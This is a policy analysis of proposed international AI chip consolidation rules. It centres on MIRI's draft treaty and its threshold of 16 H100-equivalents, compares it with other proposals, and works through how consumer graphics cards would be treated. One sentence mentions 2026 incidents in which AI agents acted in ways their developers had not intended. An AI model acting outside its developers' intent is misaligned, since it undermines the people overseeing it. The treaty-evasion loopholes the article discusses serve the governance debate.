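# Exempting consumer GPUs, small clusters and scientific supercomputers from AI chip consolidation

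## What a consolidation rule would require, and what an exemption means

AI chip consolidation is a proposed international rule that would require owners of the specialised processors used to train and run AI models to keep them at sites declared to an international body and open to its inspectors. The aim is to prevent anyone from secretly building a system more capable than a treaty allows. Any such rule needs a lower limit, because similar processors are also used in video gaming, university laboratories and the national supercomputers that forecast the weather. Exemptions determine which owners of these processors the rule would not cover.

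No government has adopted a consolidation rule. The proposal discussed here is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published in November 2025. MIRI's researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of AI training, restrict some research and track AI chips. They say the political will for this does not yet exist.

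### Chips, clusters and how to measure them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to compute the colour of each pixel on a screen, but they also suit training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia, the dominant maker, now sells GPUs for data centres alongside its gaming cards. An AI chip is any processor suited to training or running AI models, including GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and other accelerators. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or a little over $30,000 each.

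A cluster is a group of chips joined by fast connections so that they can work on one job. Large models need clusters partly for memory, since an H100 holds 80 gigabytes and the biggest models need far more, but mainly because they require so much arithmetic. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the chips have to exchange partial results throughout. Running a finished model, called inference, needs much less communication between chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that frontier development takes thousands of AI chips.

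Every proposal uses two units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication, and the total FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the US government uses in its export controls, measures a chip's speed. *Article II*, an earlier wording of MIRI's draft on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines TPP as twice the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. The number of steps is doubled because each step contains two operations. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,980 trillion, which gives the same TPP, so a chip doesn't get a higher TPP just by using less precise numbers. One H100-equivalent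 is a TPP of 15,840 from any number of chips, so four chips with a TPP of 3,960 each make one.

MIRI's draft also limits training directly, by total FLOP. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) need advance approval. The government concerned must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both sign before the run begins. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

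The link between these limits and a cap on unmonitored chips is simple division. Suppose 16 H100s train with 8-bit numbers and achieve half their top speed:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, so the same 16 chips would need two years to reach it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would take them eight years, while 1,000 H100s would finish in about 47 days. Anyone who stays under a small chip limit can still train models, but not very large ones in a useful time.

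### What owners would have to do

Article V of the draft, which covers consolidation, would bind governments, and they would have to bind chip owners through their own laws. The US Congress did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with an implementing act in 1998. The main duties apply to what the draft calls a covered chip cluster, which is, in brief, any set or network of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

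Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and give the international body a register of the chips. The register must list their location, type, number, serial numbers where these exist, and how they are connected. Governments must update it at least every 90 days. They must also keep the sites few enough to monitor and easy enough to reach, for which the draft gives the example of being within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights.

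The international body must receive 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, within a country or across a border, and must approve it in advance. Inspectors may observe the move. Emergency moves are an exception, but must be reported as soon as practicable. A broken chip counts as a working one until the body has certified its destruction, and the owner may not scrap it unsupervised or sell parts from it without permission. Otherwise an owner could write off a chip on paper, repair it and use it at a hidden site.

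The draft requires continuous checks on what the chips in a declared facility are doing. The methods it lists include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running a sample of the owner's declared work to see whether the results match. If none of these gives inspectors enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and stay off. This may be the draft's most serious provision for owners, since a firm could comply with everything and still lose the use of its hardware.

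Consolidation would not require owners to give up title to their chips, according to the notes to the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands, with monitoring added. Owners of smaller sets may have to send their chips to a bigger site, losing physical control of them but still using them over the network. The notes describe this as no great burden because cloud customers already work that way. Under the November draft, sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents can be converted in place if inspectors can secure them, and clusters under roughly 1,000 have to move. For sizes in between, the draft says only that chips must leave any site that inspectors cannot secure. Governments could also buy chips outright or offer incentives, such as subsidised electricity, to owners who bring theirs in early.

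The deadline for small clusters comes before governments are expected to have found them all. Article V allows 120 days for every covered cluster. The schedule in an appendix on finding chips has governments monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. A small owner who had not complied would be in breach after four months, and the authorities might not find the cluster until 20 months later.

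The conference version changed none of these duties. It contains the main argument without the treaty articles, for which it refers readers to the November paper, and it keeps both training thresholds and the line at 16 H100-equivalents. The earlier website text names a different supervising body from the November draft, counts an H100 as 990 trillion operations per second rather than 989, and lacks the chip memory test that the November draft added to its definition of a cluster.

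### Four levels of duty

"Exempt" is a slippery word here, because a consolidation rule contains several duties and an owner can escape one while still owing another.

| Duty | What it means for the owner | Who bears it under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Buys, sells and uses hardware freely | Owners of processors that do not count as AI chips |
| Tracking of sales | Keeps the hardware at home, but purchases and resales leave a record | Owners of AI chips at or below the line |
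| Declaration in place | Registers the hardware and admits inspectors; it stays put | Large data centres |
| Relocation | Sends the chips to a declared facility and uses them remotely | Owners of smaller clusters above the line |

A consolidation rule can disrupt a small owner more than a large one, because watching one huge site takes inspectors far less time than watching a thousand small ones. A company with 100,000 chips keeps its building and gains some resident inspectors, while a company with 24 has to move its chips out of its server room.

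Suppose the company with 24 chips makes visual effects and keeps them in one building, in three servers of eight H100s each. The website text gives this arrangement as an example of a covered cluster. A politician who promises to exempt small firms could mean that this one may keep its servers on the premises but must still register them and accept cameras and visits from inspectors. The promise could also cover registration, which would leave the supplier's sales records as the only trace of the chips. A complete exemption would remove those records too, and the authorities would have no way of telling whether the firm had 24 chips or 240.

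MIRI's draft is least settled on tracking. Article V lets owners keep sets below the threshold outside declared facilities and requires governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales, which the notes interpret as sales above 1 H100-equivalent. The notes mention compulsory registration of every such chip as a stricter alternative, but the draft does not adopt it. However, the 14-day notice clause covers AI chip transfers of any size, and the manufacturing article requires governments to track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, these provisions leave a small owner no way to buy a new chip and keep it at home, though the owner may keep an old one there. This looks like loose drafting rather than policy, but an exemption that protects only hardware people already own would lapse as that hardware wore out.

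Chips exempt from consolidation are still subject to the limits on training. The owner of exactly 16 H100s may keep them in a garage, but a training run lasting more than about a week at the speed worked out above would pass 10^22 FLOP and need approval, with inspectors on site. A single H100 would take about 117 days to reach that total.

### Exempting by quantity, by device or by purpose

The line at 16 H100-equivalents exempts chips by quantity. To apply it, an inspector has to identify each model of chip, add up the TPP and divide by 15,840. This is easy, but the total for one site doesn't show whether the chips are exempt, because they may be part of a larger set. The draft therefore forbids owners to network small sets into a large one, to rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring, or to break up a covered cluster so that the pieces fall below the line. To enforce these bans,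 an inspector would have to know what else the owner holds, what the chips connect to, and what the owner had before the agreement took effect. For example, two firms could each have 12 identical chips at a single address, but one could be in violation because it had moved another 12 across town the week before.

Inspectors would also have trouble getting access, because routine visits apply to declared facilities and an exempt owner has none. A foreign government that suspected an exempt owner of a violation would need a challenge inspection, which requires consensus in the coalition's governing council. The draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country. In practice, national police and regulators would do most of the checking.

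An exemption by type of device works from a list of products. Smartphone processors are the easy case. Some of the same manufacturing processes produce phone chips and AI chips, but the finished products are easy to tell apart because current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory that feed data to the processor very fast) and dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. MIRI's draft does not restrict trade among its members in advanced chips that are not AI chips. An inspector would only have to identify the part, and one technical finding would cover every unit sold, so this kind of exemption is by far the easiest to run and the least intrusive.

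Exempting hardware by device would be difficult because the draft's definition of an AI chip includes hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it, which might well include a powerful graphics card. MIRI's team found no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so it chose to rely on total capacity. A rule that exempted particular devices would still have to draw that line for each model and revise it as products changed.

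The third possible ground for exemption is purpose, which MIRI's draft applies to training. The international body may authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these can permit runs above even the Strict Threshold, under the body's oversight. The draft has no equivalent purpose-based exemption from its rules on where chips are located. Its definition of a covered cluster includes every supercomputer, whatever it computes, though the draft allows gentler inspection methods at sensitive sites.

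An inspector applying a purpose test has to establish what the chips are calculating and keep checking, because the same machine can simulate a storm one day and train a language model the next. An owner's statement of purpose proves little without access to the machine or a trustworthy record of its work. A purpose exemption can therefore let an owner keep the chips where they are, or loosen the restrictions on their use, but it can hardly excuse the owner from declaring them, because an inspector who does not know where a machine is cannot find out what it is being used for.

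## The line at 16 H100-equivalents and the lines in other proposals

Under MIRI's draft, the definition of a covered chip cluster determines whether a small owner is exempt from consolidation. The definition consists of a quantity and a rule about which chips to count together.

An exempt owner may hold a combined capacity of up to 16 H100-equivalents, or 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. Inspectors would add up the rated TPP of every chip, so running chips slowly or leaving half of them idle would not lower the total. The limit stays fixed as chips improve, so the number of chips an exempt owner may hold shrinks over time. If each chip is four times as fast as an H100, the owner may hold four.

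Chips count together if they pass any one of three tests in the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website:

- The chips are in the same physical place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- The owners have networked the chips to work on jobs together.

Chips can meet the location test even if no cable connects them. The text sets no maximum distance, but one of its examples treats a building as a single place. Three research groups that each kept an eight-GPU server in the same building would therefore together have a covered cluster, even if they had never run a job across the servers. That seems harsh, but the rule is presumably meant to cover servers that someone could connect in an afternoon.

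The bandwidth test matters for machines in different places. Its limit of 25 gigabits per second is well above the speed of an ordinary home or office connection and well below that of the links inside an AI data centre. The limit applies to the combined bandwidth, so three machines with a 10-gigabit link between each pair would exceed it with a total of 30 gigabits per second. The joint-work test has no minimum speed, so it covers people in several cities who train one model over ordinary internet connections.

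MIRI's definition covers any "set" of AI chips above the limit as well as any networked cluster, but MIRI doesn't define "set". Read literally, 17 H100s owned by 17 strangers in different cities would count as a set, and the three tests would have no purpose. MIRI can't have meant this, since in its notes it discusses "loose" chips in private hands separately from covered clusters. A final treaty would have to limit a set to chips with one owner or at one site.

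MIRI's examples of systems over the line include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 GPUs of the generation after the H100. Those GPUs are faster than H100s, so the rack exceeds 72 H100-equivalents. MIRI also lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, which is over the line only if each chip has more than half the capacity of an H100. MIRI doesn't list the standard server with eight H100s, but two of them come to exactly 16 and are still exempt. Adding a third in the same building, as at the visual-effects company, puts all three over the line.

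The last example, "every supercomputer", doesn't follow from the definition, because only AI chips count towards the total and a supercomputer built from ordinary processors may have none. The example would cover the operator of such a machine even though the definition would exempt them.

### Why MIRI chose 16

MIRI's team explains its reasons for the chip limit in the notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, starting with how it fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the training limit that requires approval and two years to reach the one that is banned, so a person with undeclared chips could do a small run but would find a banned one impractical. MIRI calls the assumptions behind these times (8-bit numbers, half the top speed) realistic but optimistic, so real runs would probably take longer.

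The 8-bit assumption matters because, under the draft, a run's total is either the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Somebody who trains with 8-bit numbers therefore can't count two operations as one FLOP. With 16-bit numbers at the same half speed, the chips would perform half as many operations per second, and both times would double.

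The same arithmetic gives these times for other numbers of H100s:

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of an existing model) | 10^24 FLOP (ban on any training run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 32 | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
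| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |

The column for 10^23 FLOP weakens MIRI's argument. 16 H100s take two years to reach the ban when training a model from scratch, but many small owners start from a model that someone else has released. Under the draft, any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as further training, and 16 H100s reach the ban on that in 73 days. An exempt owner could therefore break an outright prohibition on hardware that inspectors have no routine right to visit. It's hard to know how much this matters. Scher and colleagues list, among the major risks to their agreement, new methods that make much better use of further training.

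MIRI also expects that, with a ban on AI research in force, whatever people could do on 16 H100s in a realistic time would pose minimal risk. In a separate explanation of its training limits, it concedes that this is a gamble. Monitored runs could use only algorithms that predate the agreement, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the draft relies on illicit research not making runs of that size dangerous.

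Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and MIRI points out that nobody would cross the line by accident with a few old gaming consoles. An owner would need dozens of the fastest gaming cards to reach it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, similarly predicts "minimal impact on consumer hardware". This is a good argument about hobbyists, but a much weaker one about hospitals or university departments, which might well spend $500,000 on a set of 16.

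MIRI's notes describe sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, those with 1,000 as unclear and those with fewer than 100 as potentially quite difficult. MIRI says it chose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. That explains why the limit isn't 4, but not why it isn't 1,000, and MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. A limit of 16 does give the authorities legal grounds to act if they learn of a cluster of 50 chips from a sales record or a whistleblower.

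The notes also describe a staged alternative, in which governments would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. A drawback is that states would have more time to hide chips. MIRI cites as a precedent the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries could hardly detect them. That precedent also supports stopping the stages at the smallest size inspectors can find, which MIRI doesn't propose.

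MIRI's list of reasons ends with a caveat that the line may have to be lowered, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. The international body would be responsible for reviewing the line.

### Eight, sixteen or sixty-four

The 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, suggested that international monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, the number in one standard server. A footnote to the treaty text on the website of the same name describes 16 as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" and as likely still safe for some time, but gives no calculation to support the doubling. MIRI's doubts about enforcing lower limits probably contributed to the increase.

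Going back to 8 would double all the times in the table, but the gain might not last. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to train a model to a given capability falls threefold each year, and the size of cluster that inspectors need to watch falls at the same rate. At that pace, eight months of progress would cancel out the cut from 16 to 8. A line that was right at 16 would have to drop to about 5 after one year and about 1 after two and a half. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster than threefold, and imagines the agreement taking effect a year or two after its proposal, so the line would lose some of its effect before the first inspection.

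This is MIRI's main reason for wanting to restrict AI research as well as hardware. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable anyway. The exemption for small owners therefore depends heavily on the research ban, a more controversial part of the agreement. If the ban failed, any line that spared consumers would stop working within a few years, whether it was set at 8, 16 or 64 H100-equivalents.

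The figure of 64 comes from a reader who objected online that 16 was too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader estimated that 16 H100s at half speed, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would need 1,981 years to match that. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought a looser rule would be safe. It would be enough if an unmonitored cluster needed about 50 years to reach the frontier, even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms:

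5 × 10^26 ÷ 10 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP

5 × 10^25 ÷ 50 years ≈ 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second

3.2 × 10^16 ÷ (0.5 × 10^15 per chip) ≈ 64 chips

MIRI made two points in its reply. The smaller one was that developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of an H100 to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. MIRI didn't apply this to the reader's own answer, but the doubling cuts it from 64 chips to 32. The larger point was that the two sides had different targets. MIRI wants to keep unmonitored clusters away from 10^24 FLOP, and the other side's target of 5 × 10^26 is 500 times as much. Under MIRI's training limits, 64 H100s would reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP in six months.

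The argument over 16 or 64 is mostly about how capable a model the world can tolerate. MIRI accepts that today's frontier models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It sets its limit below them because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would take, because current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, and because better algorithms will let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model by the time an agreement starts. The reader takes the absence of a catastrophe as evidence that the limit could safely be higher. That was easier to accept before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted in ways their developers had not intended. None of those incidents came close to causing human extinction, but they make today's largest models a less reassuring benchmark.

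The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would use up the allowance in just over two years of a 50-year plan. The research ban would therefore have to work about as well to justify a line at 64 as to justify one at 16.

Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. If someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which the commenter considered possible, a single H100 could do it in a little over a day. No rule on chips could prevent that, so the commenter thought a plan should not depend on one. This is speculative, since nobody has shown that such a small run could produce superintelligence, but any hardware line does depend on dangerous training continuing to require a lot of compute.

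### Lines in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them contain numerical thresholds. The other four, which include work by Akash Wasil and colleagues and by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, deal mainly with verification and leave the threshold open. MIRI's draft is the only one of the eight that includes chip consolidation. In the others, hardware limits determine who needs a licence or which machines are illegal.

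Besides MIRI's, the proposals with numbers are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the "compute pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). Miotti also co-wrote an earlier draft treaty (2023) that would have capped the computing power used in AI training worldwide. The table also includes that draft, a 2023 US executive order and an October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause". The conversions into H100s assume 16-bit operations. With 8-bit operations, the same speeds would take half as many chips.

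| Proposal | Limits on training | Limit on hardware | Small owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (2025) | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Keep their chips, subject to the training limits |
| Compute-cap treaty draft (2023) | Regulation above 10^21 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | No number; governments report "large concentrations" | No stated exemption |
| Compute pause button (2025) | Ban above 10^25 FLOP | No number of its own | No stated exemption; tracking of chips and buyers |
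| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) | No hardware licence below 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) | No hardware licence below 10^18 |
| US executive order (2023, rescinded) | Report above 10^26 operations | Report above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) | No reporting duty for smaller clusters |
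| Hardwired pause (2026) | No new frontier models for about 10 years | Chip design: able to train or not | Old chips registered, then phased out |

MIRI's line is the lowest. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, and the next lowest limit, in *A Narrow Path*, is about six times that. Under MIRI's draft, a university with 80 H100s would have to send its chips to a declared facility, but it would need no hardware licence under *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human*.

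But exempt owners could reach the training ban soonest under MIRI's line. At full rated speed, a cluster just below the licensing limit in *A Narrow Path* would need more than 300 years to reach that plan's ban of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster just below Aguirre's limit would need about 32 years to reach his, and 16 H100s would need two years to reach MIRI's. The gap exists because MIRI's ban is a thousand times lower than the other two. A proposal that allows large models under licence can exempt a cluster of 100 or 1,000 chips. If MIRI kept its ban but raised its line to 100 H100s, an exempt owner could reach the ban in four months.

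Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. Applied strictly, this principle rules out exempting a cluster of any size, because even a single H100 will eventually pass 10^22 FLOP. A hardware threshold therefore requires an assumption about how long a violator would be willing to wait or how long detection would take. MIRI assumes that 730 days of continuous training would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze consumer GPUs, and write that others will have to study whether those chips could be used to violate an agreement.

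In two of the proposals, small owners can't tell whether the rules cover them. The 2023 treaty draft would make governments report large concentrations of advanced hardware, but it gives no figure for "large". It defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build AI systems above 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in about 12 days on MIRI's assumptions, or longer if one counts 32-bit operations, as the treaty does. Read literally, the definition would cover a single data-centre chip, so only the word "large" would protect small owners.

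Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to limit the total FLOP in a run, and Koopmanschap and Barten record their ban as 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a cluster speed of 10^20 operations per second only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. They would rather build the restrictions into the hardware, such as by capping how much computation chips can do or how owners can link them. That might spare small owners from having to move anything, but it depends on hardware features that they admit are not all ready to use. Under their method for keeping a threshold up to date, an expert panel would meet regularly and adjust the limit whenever a new model matched the previous best performance with less computation.

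The figure of 10^20 operations per second also appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order required companies to report clusters above that capacity if the machines were in one data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Under MIRI's definition, being in one place is enough. The order required only reporting, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The training thresholds in current law, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53, are also far above MIRI's. These laws regulate the developers of large models and do not limit how many chips a person may own.

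### The hardwired pause

The October 2026 proposal draws its line by chip design instead of chip count. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed that manufacturers stop making chips capable of training new frontier models for about ten years. Manufacturers would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also set them up to run only models that had passed safety standards.

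This plan still needs a way to deal with existing chips. Fithian said governments would have to find and register the vast majority of them, and expected this to be feasible because such expensive equipment leaves long paper trails. A business that buys $10 million of computers, for example, will report the purchase to claim the tax deduction. But $10 million is about 20 times the 2025 price of 16 H100s, so the example fits large owners better than small ones. In a Mint op-ed, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote that governments would phase out the old chips once production of inference-only chips had increased.

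Neither the interview nor the op-ed gives a chip count below which owners would be exempt from these duties, or explains how the plan would classify a gaming card. The authors accept that someone training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect, but argue that this doesn't matter because a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Fithian estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, 16 H100s would need more than 2,000 years to do the same work.

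The hardwired pause can be this relaxed because it is meant to stop progress beyond today's best models, while MIRI wants to keep new models below them. If MIRI is right that a run of 10^24 FLOP could become dangerous as algorithms improve, then the pause misses owners who could do dangerous training runs. The op-ed partly acknowledges this by making the length of a pause depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

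A line based on chip design may be gentler on small owners at first and stricter later. Under MIRI's draft, for example, a laboratory with eight H100s that trains models to read medical scans is below the line. It can keep training on those chips within the FLOP limits, although the provisions on new chips might make them hard to replace. The hardwired pause would not require the laboratory to send its chips to a bigger site, but the phase-out would eventually reach them, and the replacements on sale couldn't practically train a frontier model. How well the replacements would handle a small medical model depends on design details that have not been settled in public. The proposal would give researchers access to "scientific preserves" under international control, where training-capable chips would remain available for declared and transparent work. A laboratory that needed one would be sending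 its work to a shared facility, as MIRI's draft would require of an owner with 17 H100s.

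## Consumer graphics cards

A consumer GPU is a graphics card designed and sold for personal computers, mainly for games. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, has no such category. It lists GPUs among AI chips without qualification, so a gamer is exempt only because one gaming computer is far below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's fastest gaming cards of the last two generations are the RTX 4090 (2022) and the RTX 5090 (2025). The speeds in this table are peak ratings for the parts of each chip that multiply matrices.

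| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | about 330 trillion | about 419 trillion | 990 trillion |
| TPP | about 5,285 | about 6,700 | 15,840 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB per second | 1.8 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Fastest link to other cards, each way | 32 GB per second, through the motherboard | 64 GB per second, through the motherboard | 450 GB per second, direct |

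Forty-seven RTX 4090s in one place stay under the line of 253,440 TPP, and the 48th exceeds it by 240 TPP. With RTX 5090s, the 38th card crosses it. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that high-end consumer cards sell for less than a tenth of the price of data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. A card at exactly a tenth of the price would then have 30 to 60 percent of the theoretical performance, which fits the card counts above.

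Gaming cards used to be by far the cheapest way to reach the threshold. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s would have cost about $76,000 at the launch price of $1,999 each, compared with $500,000 for 16 H100s. By late 2026 this price advantage had shrunk. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* found the card at only three third-party sellers, for at least $7,199, or about $274,000 for 38.

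The H100-equivalent doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, and gaming cards are weak on both. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 GB. Two H100s can hold it, but it takes six RTX 4090s, which must pass partial results to each other over much slower connections. Training needs several times more memory than storing the model, so the difference grows.

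The memory test in the November version of MIRI's draft partly makes up for this. A cluster exceeds the limit if its chips hold more than 1,280 GB in total, the memory of 16 H100s, regardless of their speed. Standard gaming cards reach the speed limit first, since it would take 54 RTX 4090s or 41 RTX 5090s to exceed the memory limit. Modified cards may reach the memory limit first. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with more memory for AI work. If a workshop doubled the memory of RTX 4090s to 48 GB each, 27 of them would exceed the limit.

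### Six owners of gaming cards

The following cases use invented but plausible numbers of cards.

| Owner | Hardware | H100-equivalents by speed | Over the line as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | One RTX 5090 | 0.42 | No |
| Internet café | 50 PCs with an RTX 4090 each | 16.7 | Yes |
| Shop | 60 boxed RTX 5090s | 25.4 | Yes |
| Film-rendering farm | 100 RTX 4090s in racks | 33.4 | Yes |
| Former crypto-mining farm | 1,000 old 8 GB cards, each a fifth as fast as an RTX 4090 | 67 | Yes |
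| Cloud-gaming service | 2,000 GPUs as fast as an RTX 5090 | 846 | Yes |

A gamer would not break the training limits by accident. If it trains with 8-bit numbers at half its top speed, as MIRI assumes, one RTX 5090 would need about nine months of continuous training to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and about 76 years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

The café is over the threshold because its machines are in the same place. If their cards were a quarter as fast, which would still run most games, the total would be about 4 H100-equivalents and the owner would be exempt. Under the draft, the owner of the faster machines would have to send them to a declared facility, and customers could then play only over the network. Removing three PCs would bring the café under the threshold, but the draft forbids breaking up a covered cluster to escape the rule. Enforcing these rules against the café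 seems a poor use of inspectors' time. An ordinary 1-gigabit office network carries about an eighth of a gigabyte per second, thousands of times less than the direct links between H100s, so the café is a bad training cluster unless somebody moves the cards into servers. Declaring the machines and leaving them where they are would deal with most of the risk.

The draft covers any "set" of chips and elsewhere refers to unmonitored "stockpiles", so it applies to a shop's boxed cards even though nobody has plugged them in. The shop would have to keep its stock at an inspected site and give 14 days' notice before each sale, and no retailer could operate that way. The danger is that one buyer buys all of a shop's cards, and a record of bulk sales addresses this better than moving the stock. But ten thousand RTX 5090s in a distributor's warehouse amount to more than 4,200 H100-equivalents, enough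 to justify declaring the warehouse itself.

Although the rendering farm has the strongest claim to an innocent purpose, it has the weakest case for an exemption because its cards already sit in racks with the power and cooling to run day and night. But its computers can usually render each frame of a film separately, so the farm can work with slow connections between them. The draft would let inspectors restrict the bandwidth between chips, which would hamper training. A farm that accepted slow, sealed cabling might reasonably stay where it is, although the draft doesn't offer this choice to clusters of its size.

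The memory limit can determine whether the rule covers a former mining farm. With old 8 GB cards as slow as those in the table, 161 would exceed the 1,280 GB limit, while it would take 240 to exceed the speed limit. Closing the business wouldn't exempt the cards, since the draft treats surplus chips as working ones. The rule should cover a site like this because the cards are no longer in anyone's home or used for games, so moving them is little burden to the owner.

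Cloud-gaming services run games in data centres and stream the picture to players, so they lose least from a rule that puts chips in data centres. Their main problem is distance, because players notice a delay of a fraction of a second and the servers must therefore be near them. The draft would let the international body order governments to consolidate chips into fewer sites. Cloud-gaming services should be monitored, but forcing them into distant facilities could ruin them.

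The draft's clauses on new chips, transfers and disposal have no minimum quantity. Read literally, they would bar even a gamer from taking a new card home, selling a used one without approval or throwing away a broken one unsupervised. A simple fix would be to apply the notes' threshold for monitoring sales, 1 H100-equivalent, to all these clauses. Two RTX 5090s would fall below that threshold, and three RTX 4090s would be just above it, at 15,855 TPP.

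### Weak for large training

The case for exempting gaming cards as a category, in any quantity, rests on three premises: they perform poorly in large training runs, they are spread across millions of homes, and people buy them for purposes other than training AI. If all three were true, a government could exempt every gaming card without reducing safety.

IAPS tested the weakness of gaming cards in the context of US export controls, in a study that predates GPT-5. The study simulated a Chinese effort to stockpile as many high-end consumer GPUs as possible up to 2035, and drew on the technical literature and interviews with experts in distributed computing to judge how well the cards would train large models. It had three scenarios:

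- In the baseline, the stockpiler imports cards legally and takes care not to provoke tighter controls.
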